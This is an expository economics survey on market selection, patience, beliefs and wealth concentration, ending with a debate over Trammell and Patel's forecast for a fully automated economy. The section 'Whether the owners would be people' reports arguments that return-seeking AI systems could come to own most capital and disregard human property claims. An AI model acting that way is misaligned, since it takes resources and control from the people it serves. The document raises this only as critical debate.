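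The proof uses the case where one investor has almost no wealth left. The other investor alone then determines prices, which makes it possible to calculate exactly whose wealth grows faster. Both survive if each investor's wealth grows faster than the other's whenever that investor has almost none left.

Suppose both investors have γ = 5, growth has a volatility of 2 per cent, and one of them, the optimist, overestimates growth by 0.4 percentage points. They can trade a safe asset and a stock, a claim on the economy's total output. The table, calculated from QuantEcon's formulas, shows how many percentage points a year faster the nearly extinct investor's wealth grows than the other's.

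| Source of the difference | Optimist nearly extinct, ψ = 1.5 | Optimist nearly extinct, ψ = 0.2 (standard utility) | Accurate investor nearly extinct, either ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on the portfolio | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Volatility of the portfolio | −0.16 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Saving | +0.40 | −0.64 | 0 |
| Total | +0.64 | −0.40 | +0.40 |

When the accurate investor sets prices, the stock earns an average of 0.2 points a year more than the safe asset. The accurate investor holds stock worth exactly their own wealth, while the optimist borrows to hold stock worth three times their own. The extra stock adds 0.40 points a year to the optimist's average return, but the larger swings reduce their compound growth by 0.16 points.

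The optimist also expects a high return, and the effect on saving depends on ψ. A higher expected return makes people save more if ψ is above 1, but if ψ is below 1 they feel richer and spend more. At ψ = 1 the effects cancel, as they did for logarithmic utility. An optimist with ψ = 1.5 saves enough to recover, but one with ψ = 0.2 does not.

When the optimist owns nearly everything, the stock is so expensive that it earns 0.2 points less than the safe asset. The accurate investor sells the stock short and gains 0.40 points a year relative to the optimist. Both investors therefore survive when ψ is 1.5, whereas only the accurate one survives under standard utility.

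The outcome also depends on γ. QuantEcon works through a case with ψ at about 1.5 and an optimist whose error is 0.5 percentage points. If γ is below about 0.4, either investor may dominate, because whoever falls behind takes large gambles that can make the loss worse. The accurate investor dominates when γ is between about 0.4 and 1.5, and both survive when it is between about 1.5 and 10.7. Above that, the optimist dominates, because the reward for holding stock outweighs the loss from the error. In every case, both can survive only if γ exceeds 1/ψ. Pessimists survive in a much narrower range of cases, because they hold less of an asset that pays a premium.

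In an earlier version of the paper, Borovička (2013) argues that many economists already use parameters in the range where both investors survive, because recursive preferences fit asset returns better than standard utility does. However, the result assumes that the investors are equally patient and never revise their beliefs.

### Effective discount factors and beliefs

*Survival in Speculative Markets* (Dindo, 2019) gives another explanation of why standard utility is special. Under logarithmic utility, β alone determines how much a trader saves, and beliefs alone determine how the trader divides those savings among events. Any other trader's effective discount factor and effective beliefs are the β and beliefs that would lead a logarithmic trader to make the same choices. Consumption shares then follow the updating formula from the previous section, with the effective values in place of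 the true ones.

Someone with correct beliefs can have inaccurate effective beliefs. In the example above, the portfolio with the fastest compound growth at the accurate investor's prices holds stock worth five times the owner's wealth. The accurate but cautious investor holds stock equal in value to their wealth, and the optimist holds three times their wealth in stock, so the optimist's mistake partly corrects for excessive caution.

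Under standard utility, a change in saving offsets any such gain from a better portfolio, and only true discount factors and true beliefs matter for long-run survival. Dindo finds that a slight change in one trader's preferences can undo this offset and let both traders survive. The result also holds in some economies with more than two traders.

### What this implies for unequal patience

Borovička's investors are equally patient, but QuantEcon's formulas also apply when patience differs. Reducing an investor's discount rate by one percentage point raises the yearly growth rate of their wealth by ψ percentage points, entirely because they save more. If two investors have the same beliefs, γ and ψ, their growth rates differ only because of patience, so the more patient one dominates whatever the values of γ and ψ.

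When investors disagree, a difference in patience can outweigh the forces that let both survive. In the example with ψ = 1.5, an optimist with almost no wealth left has an advantage of 0.64 percentage points a year. The accurate investor overcomes this advantage and dominates if their discount rate is more than 0.43 points lower than the optimist's. If the optimist's discount rate is more than 0.27 points lower, the accurate investor vanishes. Both therefore survive only if they are almost equally patient. Doubling the optimist's error would widen the range of discount-rate differences at which both survive from about 0.7 to 2.8 points, which is still less than the 4.1-point gap between the fund's principals.

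### Patience that falls with wealth

A party's patience may change as it grows richer or poorer. Borovička compares the survival conditions with increasing marginal impatience, a condition Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey introduced in 1984. Under this condition, people discount the future more as they become richer and less as they become poorer. Lucas and Stokey showed that it can produce a stable division in which everyone keeps a positive share.

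For example, suppose the patient principal's discount rate is 1 per cent plus 6 percentage points times its share of the fund, and the impatient principal's is 3 per cent plus 6 percentage points times its own share. When the patient principal has two-thirds of the fund, both discount at 5 per cent and neither wants to trade. If the patient principal's share were 80 per cent, its rate would be 5.8 per cent and the other's 4.2 per cent, so the patient principal would consume more now and its share would fall.

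In this example, both principals survive only if their discount rates rise by more than the original gap of 2 points as they go from owning nothing to owning everything. If the rates rose by only 1 point instead of 6, the patient principal would discount at 2 per cent even with the whole fund. The impatient one would discount at 3 per cent with nothing, and would vanish as before.

Lucas and Stokey assume that people's preferences make them less patient as they get richer, whereas in Borovička's model an investor's saving changes because prices change. Lucas and Stokey's assumption is open to doubt, since poverty might just as well make people less patient. In Hayashi's model, for instance, richer families become more patient, and the gap between classes widens.

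The table lists what decides survival in each setting when markets are complete.

| Setting | Traits that decide survival | Can parties of unequal patience both survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded total, standard utility | Patience and accuracy | Only in a tie |
| Growing total, constant γ | Patience, accuracy, and γ times growth | Only in a tie |
| Growing total, same utility, γ rising without limit | Patience and accuracy, against the rise in γ | Yes, if γ rises fast enough |
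| Consumption judged against others' | Patience, accuracy, and effective γ times growth | Only in a tie |
| Shared recursive preferences, different beliefs | Patience, size and direction of errors, γ and ψ, sometimes luck | Yes, if the gap in patience is small |
| Impatience rising with wealth | How strongly wealth changes patience | Yes, if the change outweighs the original gap |

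## How missing markets, borrowing limits and new entrants keep the impatient in

Most of the parties considered so far lived forever and could sell any of their future income, including income they would receive only in certain circumstances. Real people die, can pledge little of their future income, and lack markets for most of the risks they face. These limits often keep impatient people in the economy, though some of the limits make who stays depend on beliefs and luck rather than patience.

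### Accurate traders who cannot bet

Blume and Easley constructed an economy in which a missing market lets a mistaken trader displace an accurate one. People can trade only one asset, which returns two units for each unit invested. The accurate trader knows this, while the mistaken one, an optimist, always expects three. Both have the same patience and starting wealth, no later income, and a relative risk aversion, γ, of 1/2. A third trader sells them the asset.

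A trader who expects R units back for each unit saved will save the fraction

β^(1/γ) R^(1/γ − 1)

of their wealth. When γ is 1/2 this is β²R, and in the example β² is 1/8. The accurate trader therefore saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths. Since both actually earn a return of two, the accurate trader's wealth halves each period and the optimist's falls by only a quarter. Both shrink because the traders live off their savings, but after ten periods the accurate trader has less than 2 per cent of what the two own together.

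Optimistic buyers push up the asset's price, which lowers its true return, so it is sensible for the accurate trader to spend more now. But the accurate trader has no way to exploit the disagreement. If people could trade a separate claim that paid only when the asset returned three units, the accurate trader could sell such claims to the optimist and never have to pay out.

Patience still matters in this economy. At the same returns, a discount factor of 0.43 would let the accurate trader keep up with the optimist, whose factor is 0.35. If a period lasts 20 years, the yearly factors are about 0.96 and 0.95, so a difference of about 0.01 makes up for expecting a return of 3.5 per cent a year when the optimist expects 5.6. The example also depends on γ being below 1, because a higher expected return raises saving only in that case.

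### One asset and two incomes

The more patient trader's consumption can shrink towards zero even when everyone's beliefs are correct. Beker and Chattopadhyay (2009), in *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium*, study a market with two traders and a single asset that lasts one period and always pays something. In their leading example, a worker receives a random income forever, while an investor with logarithmic utility has only initial wealth. For some assets, the investor's consumption tends to zero with probability one, even if the investor is slightly more patient than the worker.

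The reason lies in how the asset's payoff fits the worker's needs. Let x be the worker's marginal utility divided by the investor's. Combining the two traders' saving conditions gives

x(t+1) = (β_investor / β_worker) × m × x(t),

where m is the asset's payoff times the worker's marginal utility next year, divided by the average value of that product. By construction m averages one. In complete markets the traders would insure each other until only patience changed x. With a single asset, m keeps varying.

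Suppose m is 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. One year of each multiplies x by 0.96, so in the long run x shrinks towards zero although m averages one. The investor's marginal utility then grows without limit relative to the worker's, and the investor vanishes. If m is instead 1 + d or 1 − d, greater patience saves the investor only if

log(β_investor / β_worker) > −½ log(1 − d²).

Swings of 10 per cent outweigh a gap of half a percentage point in discount rates. To outweigh the gap between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the swings would have to be 28 per cent in each direction every year. The arithmetic is the same as for the trader who believed that a fair coin lands heads 64 per cent of the time. A missing market can therefore quite easily reverse the effect of a small difference in patience, but a large difference is harder to overcome.

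Beker and Chattopadhyay also prove that, in general, if markets remain effectively incomplete forever, either one trader vanishes or both traders' consumption comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. Each year some event moves the ratio of marginal utilities against a given trader, and over infinite time such events occur in runs of every length.

A trader with an income of their own usually avoids the first outcome. Suppose that the chances of next year's incomes depend only on this year's, and that a trader's income never falls below some positive minimum. If debts stay within fixed bounds, then in most such economies that trader's consumption can't tend to zero, however impatient they are. For it to do so, the trader would have to hold debt at exact levels through very long runs of the same event, and most patterns of income make that impossible. If both traders have such incomes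 and markets stay incomplete, neither vanishes, but each repeatedly comes close to destitution.

### Wrong beliefs that substitute for patience

Pessimism can make an impatient person save as much as a patient one. Suppose two workers have the same income each year, 60 units in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and good and bad years are equally likely. Both have logarithmic utility and can trade only a one-year bond. The patient worker has a discount factor of 0.99 and correct beliefs. The impatient worker has a discount factor of 0.95 and believes the chance of a bad year is 61 per cent. If the bond is priced so that the patient worker doesn't want to trade, the impatient worker doesn't either, because fear of a bad year offsets impatience. Each therefore consumes their own income for ever, and both survive.

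In complete markets, both impatience and inaccurate beliefs would drive the pessimistic worker out. The patient worker could bet against the pessimist's forecasts, using claims that pay out in good or bad years, as well as lend. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, prove that such a trader can survive in a class of incomplete-market economies with two traders, and that the survivor's errors affect prices. If the pessimistic worker learned the truth, the worker would want to borrow, which would raise the interest rate and might eventually ruin the worker.

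Coury and Sciubba's more general result concerns false beliefs that leave behaviour unchanged. A trader's choices must be consistent with the price of every asset, which gives one equation per asset. If there are fewer assets than possible events, these equations can't determine the probability the trader gives to each event. So for any trader who survives, there are false beliefs that would lead to exactly the same trades. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019), in *Market Selection with Differential Financial Constraints*, object that such errors have no effect on prices or consumption. The objection is fair, and it makes the two-worker case more important for patience.

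### Unequal access to markets

Many people don't use the markets that exist. Guerdjikova and Quiggin cite an estimate that only half of households take part in the stock market, and point out that some institutions may hold only certain classes of assets. They therefore study traders with access to different sets of assets.

If one trader can use every market that another can, and others too, the trader with less access survives as long as their survival index is at least as high as the other's. The trader with more access can survive despite a lower index, provided the extra markets involve risks that matter, because traders with more accurate beliefs or greater patience cannot compete for what that trader owns in those markets.

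Protection is strongest when traders' access doesn't overlap in this way. Guerdjikova and Quiggin describe an economy in which each trader can trade between two events that nobody else can trade between, as if each farmer could make contracts only about the local harvest. All the traders survive, whatever their beliefs and discount factors, because each keeps some consumption in at least one of the two events, where nobody else can buy all of it.

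This protection disappears if even one trader with correct beliefs and access to every market is added. All survivors must then have correct beliefs and equal discount factors, so the impatient are as exposed as in complete markets. A single well-informed fund could therefore undo the effect of everyone else's restrictions.

Wider access to markets can also harm the person who gains it. A worker whose employer replaces a guaranteed pension with an account the worker must invest can insure against more risks, but can also lose bets with better-informed people. In Guerdjikova and Quiggin's model, such a worker survives only if their beliefs about the new risks are at least as accurate as those of the traders already there. If one of those traders already knows the truth, a worker who learns by Bayes' rule learns too slowly to survive. These results apply when all trade takes place at the start.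 When people trade repeatedly, survival depends on prices as well as on patience and beliefs, and no simple index predicts who survives.

### Promises that a party can break

A party can sell its late consumption only if others believe it will deliver. *Debt Constrained Asset Markets* (Kehoe and Levine, 1992) analyses people who can default at any time. Creditors can seize a defaulter's assets and exclude them from future trade in claims, but can't take all of their private income. *Asset Pricing when Risk Sharing is Limited by Default* (Alvarez and Jermann, 1998) shows that, because people can default, a plan must always give each person at least as much expected utility from then on, at every date and after every history, as they would get from living on their own income for ever.

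This condition can rule out trade between the fund's two principals entirely. Suppose either of them can leave the agreement in any year and take back half of all remaining payments. Let z(t) be the amount above 50 units that the impatient principal receives in year t. Because extra consumption is worth less and less, this principal will stay only if the discounted sum of z from that year onwards,

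A(t) = z(t) + β_I z(t+1) + β_I² z(t+2) + …,

is never negative. The patient principal gives up the same amounts but discounts them by β_P. The cost to the patient principal, B(t), works out as

B(t) = A(t) + (β_P − β_I) [A(t+1) + β_P A(t+2) + β_P² A(t+3) + …].

Every term on the right is zero or positive, so the patient principal can never gain. The equal split is the only plan that neither principal would ever abandon. Without commitment, the impatient principal therefore gets 50 units a year forever, whereas the binding plan with equal wealth gave it the equivalent of 64.9 units a year.

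A harsher penalty allows some trade. In the earlier economy, each of two households earns a wage of 35 units a year and capital produces another 30. If a defaulter loses all capital and can never trade again, but keeps the wage, the impatient household can still sell its capital for early consumption. Its consumption then falls to 35 and stays there, because from then on it would default on any plan that gave it less. Becker's equilibrium without borrowing has the same outcome. Here, lenders would refuse loans against wages even without a legal ban, because they wouldn't expect the household to repay. Alvarez and Jermann assume that everyone is equally patient, but their condition applies in the same way when patience differs.

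If wages fluctuate, exclusion from markets hurts a defaulter more because it also means losing insurance. Suppose the impatient household's wage alternates between 50 units one year and 20 the next. With logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95, defaulting in a good year is worth as much to the household as consuming a steady 32.0 units a year. An efficient plan can push the household's consumption below its average wage of 35, but from any good year onwards the plan must be worth at least as much to it as a steady 32.0.

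Greater impatience raises this floor, from 31.7 units at a discount factor of 0.99 to 33.3 at 0.80. A household that cares less about the future worries less about losing its insurance next year, so the plan has to give it more today.

*Efficiency, Equilibrium, and Asset Pricing with Risk of Default* (Alvarez and Jermann, 2000) finds that debt limits also make interest rates lower than in an economy where people cannot break their promises. In the paper's model, the people who have not reached their debt limit place the highest value on payments in the coming year, and their valuation sets the price.

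The same protection applies to traders with incorrect beliefs. *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution Under Belief Heterogeneity* (Cao, 2018) shows that they always survive if they can't pledge their future non-financial wealth, such as earnings. Whether they also keep financial wealth depends on how incomplete the markets are. If markets are incomplete enough, over-optimistic traders can prosper from speculation.

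But traders who survive may still have an unsteady standard of living. Tsyrennikov's *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Wealth Distribution and Asset Markets with Risk of Default* models traders who disagree, can bet on every event and can default. They speculate so much that the limits on their debt are always active, and wealth and consumption become more volatile. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a welfare criterion for cases where traders disagree and describes circumstances in which borrowing limits and other restrictions on trade are desirable.

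### New households without wealth

The steady arrival of new households may also keep the most patient from owning everything. In the model of Bouché and Pakhnin, the number of households grows, each newcomer lives for ever and starts with no capital, and existing households ignore newcomers' welfare. When capital and labour are substitutes and everyone has the same constant γ, the economy has exactly one equilibrium in which quantities per head stay constant. In that equilibrium, either the most patient households own all the capital or some less patient ones own part of it.

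The interest rate determines which of the two occurs. Patient newcomers have to build up capital from wages, so capital per head among the patient can stay constant only if each patient household keeps growing richer. This requires an interest rate above their discount rate. If the rate also exceeds a less patient household's discount rate, that household saves too.

A short calculation for logarithmic utility gives the dividing line. If the number of households grows at the rate n and the gross interest rate is R, the capital income of all households with discount factor β, divided by their wages, is

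(βR − 1) / (1 + n − βR)

as long as βR is between 1 and 1 + n. Suppose half of all newcomers are patient, everyone earns the same wage, and capital receives 30 per cent of total income. If only the patient own capital, their capital income must be six-sevenths of their wages, which makes β_P R equal to 1 + 6n/13. The less patient households keep some capital if β_I R is above 1, that is, if

β_P / β_I < 1 + 6n/13.

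The table shows how fast the number of households must grow when the patient ones have a discount factor of 0.99.

| Discount factor of less patient households | Yearly growth in households needed for them to keep capital |
|---|---|
| 0.985 | 1.1% |
| 0.98 | 2.2% |
| 0.97 | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 9.1% |

At ordinary rates of population growth, entry therefore lets only people almost as patient as the most patient keep their capital. Everyone else lives on wages, as in Becker's model.

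Bouché and Pakhnin show that public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital can shift the economy to the equilibrium in which less patient households own capital. Public debt, for example, adds to the assets that savers must hold. Savers will hold more relative to their wages only if the interest rate rises, and the higher rate can lead households to save when they would otherwise have saved nothing.

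### Heirs with different patience

Ramsey's families act as if they lived for ever with the same discount rate, but patient parents may have impatient children. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, give each person a constant yearly risk of death, d. The heir inherits all the wealth but draws a new discount factor at random. If the net interest rate is r, a person accumulates capital when

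β > 1 / [(1 + r)(1 − d)].

With a 4 per cent interest rate and a 2 per cent risk of death, the threshold discount factor is 0.981. People above it save until they die and leave their wealth to heirs who are, on average, less patient, while people below it run down what they inherited. If wages and interest rates are constant, the distribution of wealth settles into the same fixed pattern from any starting point, and many people own some capital at any time.

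When each generation's patience is drawn afresh, no family has a permanent advantage, but this alone doesn't keep wealth spread out. Suppose two families own the fund, have logarithmic utility and no wages, and every 50 years each draws a new annual discount factor of 0.99 or 0.95. When their draws differ, the more patient family's wealth grows almost eightfold relative to the other's over that generation. Neither family is more likely to gain over the long run, but each repeatedly ends up with nearly all the wealth, like the tied traders in the betting example. In Andolfatto and Redekop's model, wages prevent lasting ruin because they let a patient heir of a penniless family start saving again.

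Andolfatto and Redekop believe the model could explain any distribution of wealth if they chose the right distribution of discount factors, so a good fit to wealth data alone is poor evidence for it. Its predictions about how wealth changes with age are more specific and therefore easier to test.

Stefanski and Trew (2019) cite evidence that preferences persist strongly between generations and that more patient people tend to have more children. In their model, patient dynasties make up a growing share of the population, which helps to explain why the safe interest rate has declined over many centuries. If patience persists within families, wealth has longer to accumulate before an impatient heir spends it. The impatient may then become a smaller share of the population even if no family loses its capital.

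### People who value wealth itself

Some people want wealth for status or security, whatever they intend to spend. Suen (2012), in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*, adds this motive to Becker's model by letting utility depend on both consumption, c, and capital, k. A household with utility log c + θ log k, where θ measures how much it cares about wealth, keeps both constant when

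k/c = θ / (1/β − R).

Every household holds some capital at any interest rate below its own discount rate, because the pleasure of owning wealth makes up for the low return. This is not true in Becker's model, where θ is zero.

The distribution can still be very unequal. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 and an interest rate of 0.5 per cent, the patient household holds about 9 times as much wealth relative to its consumption as the impatient one. If the interest rate is 0.9 per cent, closer to the patient household's discount rate, the multiple rises to about 40. Suen finds that a stronger direct preference for wealth reduces inequality.

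When Suen calibrated the model to the United States, it reproduced a large group with little wealth and a tiny group with a great deal. But differences in patience and a taste for wealth could not explain income inequality, because everyone's earnings were too similar. Suen's full model therefore adds investment in skills. Patient people invest more in their skills, so they earn more as well as save more, and the model matches inequality in both wealth and income.

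Suen lists other exceptions to Becker's result. The most patient need not own everything if households act strategically and are large enough to influence the return on capital, or if they have private information about changes in their own needs.

### Patience and wealth in the data

Economists have often used differences in patience to make their models match actual wealth inequality. As Suen recounts, standard models in which people differ only in their luck with earnings produce too little wealth concentration at the top, and Per Krusell and Anthony Smith found in 1998 that differences in patience bring such models closer to the data. Because a modeller can usually choose the discount factors that fit best, these exercises show only that patience could matter a great deal.

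Measuring patience directly is more informative. Kreiner, Lassen and colleagues (2019) measured the patience of about 3,600 middle-aged Danes in experiments with real payments and linked the results to administrative records of their wealth. More patient people ranked considerably higher in the wealth distribution. The association was stable over time, appeared at all levels of wealth, and remained large after the researchers controlled for education, income, school grades, initial and parental wealth, credit constraints and attitudes to risk, among other things.

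These controls matter because a shortage of cash could make poor people look impatient, rather than impatience making them poor. The Danish data make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, and Kreiner and colleagues conclude that saving behaviour drives at least part of the association. Some unmeasured trait could still make people both patient and successful.

A similar pattern appears between countries. *Cross-country variation in patience, persistent current account imbalances and the external wealth* finds that countries with more patient people tend to run lasting current account surpluses, which means they lend to the rest of the world and accumulate foreign assets. This fits the theory of saving and lending, although countries differ in many other ways that are hard to separate from patience.

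Neither finding shows whether the most patient would eventually own everything. After 25 years of saving, a person with an annual discount factor of 0.99 would be only about 2.8 times as wealthy as one with a factor of 0.95, if both had logarithmic utility, equal starting wealth and no wages. We would therefore expect a clear but incomplete association between patience and wealth among the middle-aged, both under Ramsey's conjecture and in models where heirs draw their patience afresh. To distinguish between the two, researchers would have to follow the wealth and patience of the same families over several generations.

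## Patient wealth in an economy run by machines

Wages protected impatient households in several of the earlier models. In Becker's economy they lose their capital but go on consuming what they earn, and in Andolfatto and Redekop's a wage lets the heir of a penniless family start saving again. If machines did all the work, this protection would disappear. On this basis, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predict in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that without strong redistribution almost everything will eventually belong to those who are wealthiest when machines take over, or to their heirs, and within that group to the ones who save most and invest for the very long run.

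### The brake that labour provides

In a 2013 book, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers to use them, so when the rich accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise.

The strength of this brake depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. When wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of capital, firms use σ per cent more capital per worker. If capital and labour each earn what an extra unit produces, and σ is constant, multiplying capital per worker by x multiplies the ratio of capital income to wages by x^((σ − 1)/σ). The table assumes that capital initially receives 30 per cent of income.

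| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share after capital doubles once (%) | After it doubles ten times (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.6 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 37.7 | 93.2 |
| No limit | 46.2 | 99.8 |

Historical evidence points to an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust support for low substitutability in the United States. They expect advanced robots and AI to push the elasticity above 1, because machines that can run without human labour stay useful as their number grows.

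### Two fortunes

Suppose two people each own 100 units of capital in an economy without wages. Capital earns 10 per cent a year, no matter how much capital there is. One person reinvests 80 per cent of this income and the other 40 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 8 and 4 per cent a year.

| Year | Saver's wealth | Spender's wealth | Saver's share (%) | Saver's share if capital earns 30% (%) |
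|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 25 | 685 | 267 | 72.0 | 92.7 |
| 50 | 4,690 | 711 | 86.8 | 99.4 |
| 100 | 219,976 | 5,050 | 97.8 | 99.996 |

The saver consumes less than the spender for the first 29 years and more after that. The spender's consumption also grows, from 6 units in the first year to about 300 a century later. Only the spender's share of total consumption falls toward zero, whereas in the fund the impatient principal's consumption itself did.

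A higher return speeds up the divergence in the table because both people reinvest a fixed fraction of their income. If they had logarithmic utility, their shares would change at the same rate as in the fund, regardless of the return on capital.

Trammell and Patel say that income inequality would stabilize after full automation if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and had no shocks to their wealth. Even then, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (equal incomes) to 1 (one person receives everything), might settle at 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect saving rates and returns to keep differing, which would push inequality higher.

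### Who ends up with the wealth

According to Trammell and Patel, the eventual owners start out richest, are the most patient or save as though they were, follow the Kelly rule most closely when investing, and are the most willing and able to commit themselves to this behaviour.

If everyone earns the same return, a patient saver eventually overtakes a spender who started out richer. A saver who started with a thousandth of the spender's fortune would catch up after 183 years at the 10 per cent return. Initial wealth determines the final outcome only if large fortunes earn higher returns. A large fortune earning 12 per cent, with 70 per cent of that return reinvested, would grow by 8.4 per cent a year, and the saver in the table would never catch up with it.

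Some investments are open only to large investors. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. But in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a 2026 interview, Trammell guessed that owning a share of the whole economy would keep getting easier for ordinary people. That would make the initial ranking matter less and saving matter more.

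The Kelly rule matters only when returns are risky. An investor who follows it maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which produces the fastest compound growth. Suppose cash earns nothing and a risky asset either gains 60 per cent or loses 40 per cent each year, with equal probability. Like the overconfident trader in the earlier coin bets, a reckless investor who puts everything into the asset has a high average gain of 10 per cent a year, but their fortune typically shrinks by 2 per cent a year. A Kelly investor holds 42 per cent of their wealth in the asset, and their fortune typically grows by 2 per cent a year. If the reckless investor spent 1 per cent of their wealth each year and the Kelly investor spent 5 per cent, both fortunes would typically shrink at almost the same rate.

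Trammell and Patel's result about the Kelly rule assumes that everyone has the same saving rate and opportunities. Under those assumptions, the probability that approximate Kelly investors own at least any given fraction of the world, short of all of it, tends to one. When people choose how much to save, low relative risk aversion (γ) can outweigh patience, as in the growing economies described earlier. Under standard utility, a household that earns a steady return r increases its consumption by about (r − ρ)/γ a year, where ρ is its rate of time preference.

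Suppose a patient household has ρ = 1 per cent and γ = 2, and an impatient one has ρ = 5 per cent and γ = 1. At a 30 per cent return, the patient household's consumption grows by 14.5 per cent a year and the impatient household's by 25 per cent. The impatient household's consumption grows faster whenever the return is above 9 per cent, and Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 per cent. The eventual owners of such an economy could well be people with ordinary discount rates who don't mind waiting for a much richer future. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the phrase "save as though they were".

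Commitment matters because a patient founder's heirs may be less patient. In an automated economy, an heir who squanders the family's capital has no wages to rebuild it with. Trammell and Patel expect families to make more use of trusts that limit what heirs can spend, and they think AI agents may be easier to bind to a policy than people are.

### Whether the rich would keep saving

In the same interview, the economist Alex Imas doubted that many people want wealth without limit. Past tycoons bought things and built libraries before they died. Imas added that if people have as much as they want of what machines make, capital will earn less and the rich will have less reason to invest.

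Trammell answered that a few people who never have enough would be sufficient, because they would save more than everyone else and end up with most of the wealth. Trammell thinks such people already exist, and that the only reason they have not taken over the economy is that heirs and foundations dissipated their fortunes. Imas did not dispute that a few exceptions could be enough if wealth became that concentrated.

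Another doubt concerns wages. People may always want human performers, carers and teachers. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows how even a mild taste of this kind could keep labour's share of income high. Let K be a person's consumption of machine-made goods and L their consumption of human services, with

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much utility as human services. But when K doubles from 5 to 10, the value of an extra machine-made good falls to about 1/148 of what it was. If L stays the same, spending on machine-made goods falls by a factor of about 74 relative to spending on human services. As K grows without limit, labour's share approaches one.

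Trammell still expects labour's share of income to shrink in the long run. Human services take up time that people could spend on better machine-made entertainment, and some things that labour doesn't produce, such as natural beaches, will stay scarce. Some wants may also be insatiable. A utilitarian who could turn capital into happy artificial minds might value the billionth unit as much as the first. A single such person who kept accumulating could drive capital's share of income to 100%, but would have to keep control of the fortune for a very long time. This applies the selection argument to tastes instead of discount rates.

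### Whether capital can grow without limit

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that easy substitution alone does not drive labour's share to zero. Unless machines replace people perfectly in every task, capital must also grow without limit. That happens only if the return on one more machine always covers depreciation and the saver's impatience. Fast progress makes this harder by making old machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers require 3 per cent, each new machine must produce at least 33 per cent of its cost every year, for ever. If the return falls below that level, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 per cent of income.

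Albrecht's objection is a serious challenge to the claim about labour's share, but it gives less reason to think the impatient will do well. The savers in Albrecht's model all have the same discount rate. If their rates differ, accumulation stops when the return after depreciation equals the lowest rate, as in Becker's economy, and the most patient household owns all the capital. Ramsey's conjecture then holds for 70 per cent of income instead of 100, and everyone else lives on the remaining 30 per cent.

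### Whether the owners would be people

In *Dos Capital*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks they leave out the most important conditions, which are that humans survive and remain the main owners of capital, and that governments or machines respect human property at any scale, up to whole galaxies. Mowshowitz sees little reason to expect these conditions to hold once AI systems are more capable than people. AIs instructed to seek the best returns would get them, so they would end up with the capital if they could own property, and if they couldn't, they would have little stake in protecting anyone else's claims. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly predicted that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero.

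By this criticism, the logic of selection counts against Trammell and Patel's forecast, because whatever favours a patient family over an impatient one would favour an AI that reinvests everything over both. Their result still holds under their assumptions, and they do say that they are exploring what follows from them. But as a prediction about today's investors and their heirs, it requires unusually secure property. In the example with a 10 per cent return, the saver takes about a century to reach 98 per cent of the wealth. If each year brought a 1 per cent chance of a war, revolution or seizure that reset the shares, the chance of a century passing without one would be only 37 per cent.

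### Taxes and spending rules

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a global tax on capital at rates that rise with wealth. In the two-fortune example, a 50 per cent tax on both people's capital income would cut the growth of the saver's fortune to 4 per cent and the spender's to 2 per cent, so the saver's share of their combined wealth would still rise. The same tax on the saver alone would hold both shares constant.

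They acknowledge that such a tax would do more damage than it does today, because saving would determine how fast the whole economy grows. Capital would also move abroad more easily to avoid the tax. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a 5 per cent return, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. At a 100 per cent return, this would take less than a year.

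Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax on capital income would fall on workers as long as wages matter. If savers insist on a 3 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax makes them save less until capital earns 6 per cent before tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. Trammell and Patel defend the tax on the grounds that little else will limit inequality once labour has lost its value.

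An inheritance tax might do less to discourage saving, since people seem to care less about their heirs' consumption than about their own. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that about half of bequests are money left over because someone died sooner than they had planned for. Mowshowitz replies that in a world with such technology the rich may not die, so there would be no inheritances to tax.

Governments could also require everyone to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as the United States requires foundations to spend 5 per cent of their assets. At a 10 per cent return, a 5 per cent minimum would cut the saver's growth from 8 to 5 per cent, still faster than the spender's 4 per cent. At a 30 per cent return, it would not affect the saver, who would already be spending 6 per cent of wealth. A useful minimum would therefore have to rise with returns. Mowshowitz objects that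 nobody could define spending clearly and that the rule would cause enormous waste.

The economist Tom Holden prefers to tax consumption, because he thinks inequality in consumption is what matters. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not distort saving in an economy where capital alone drives growth. The tax would take the same proportion of spending at every date, so nobody could reduce it by spending earlier or later. But they say it would only slow the concentration of capital, which would still eventually become complete.

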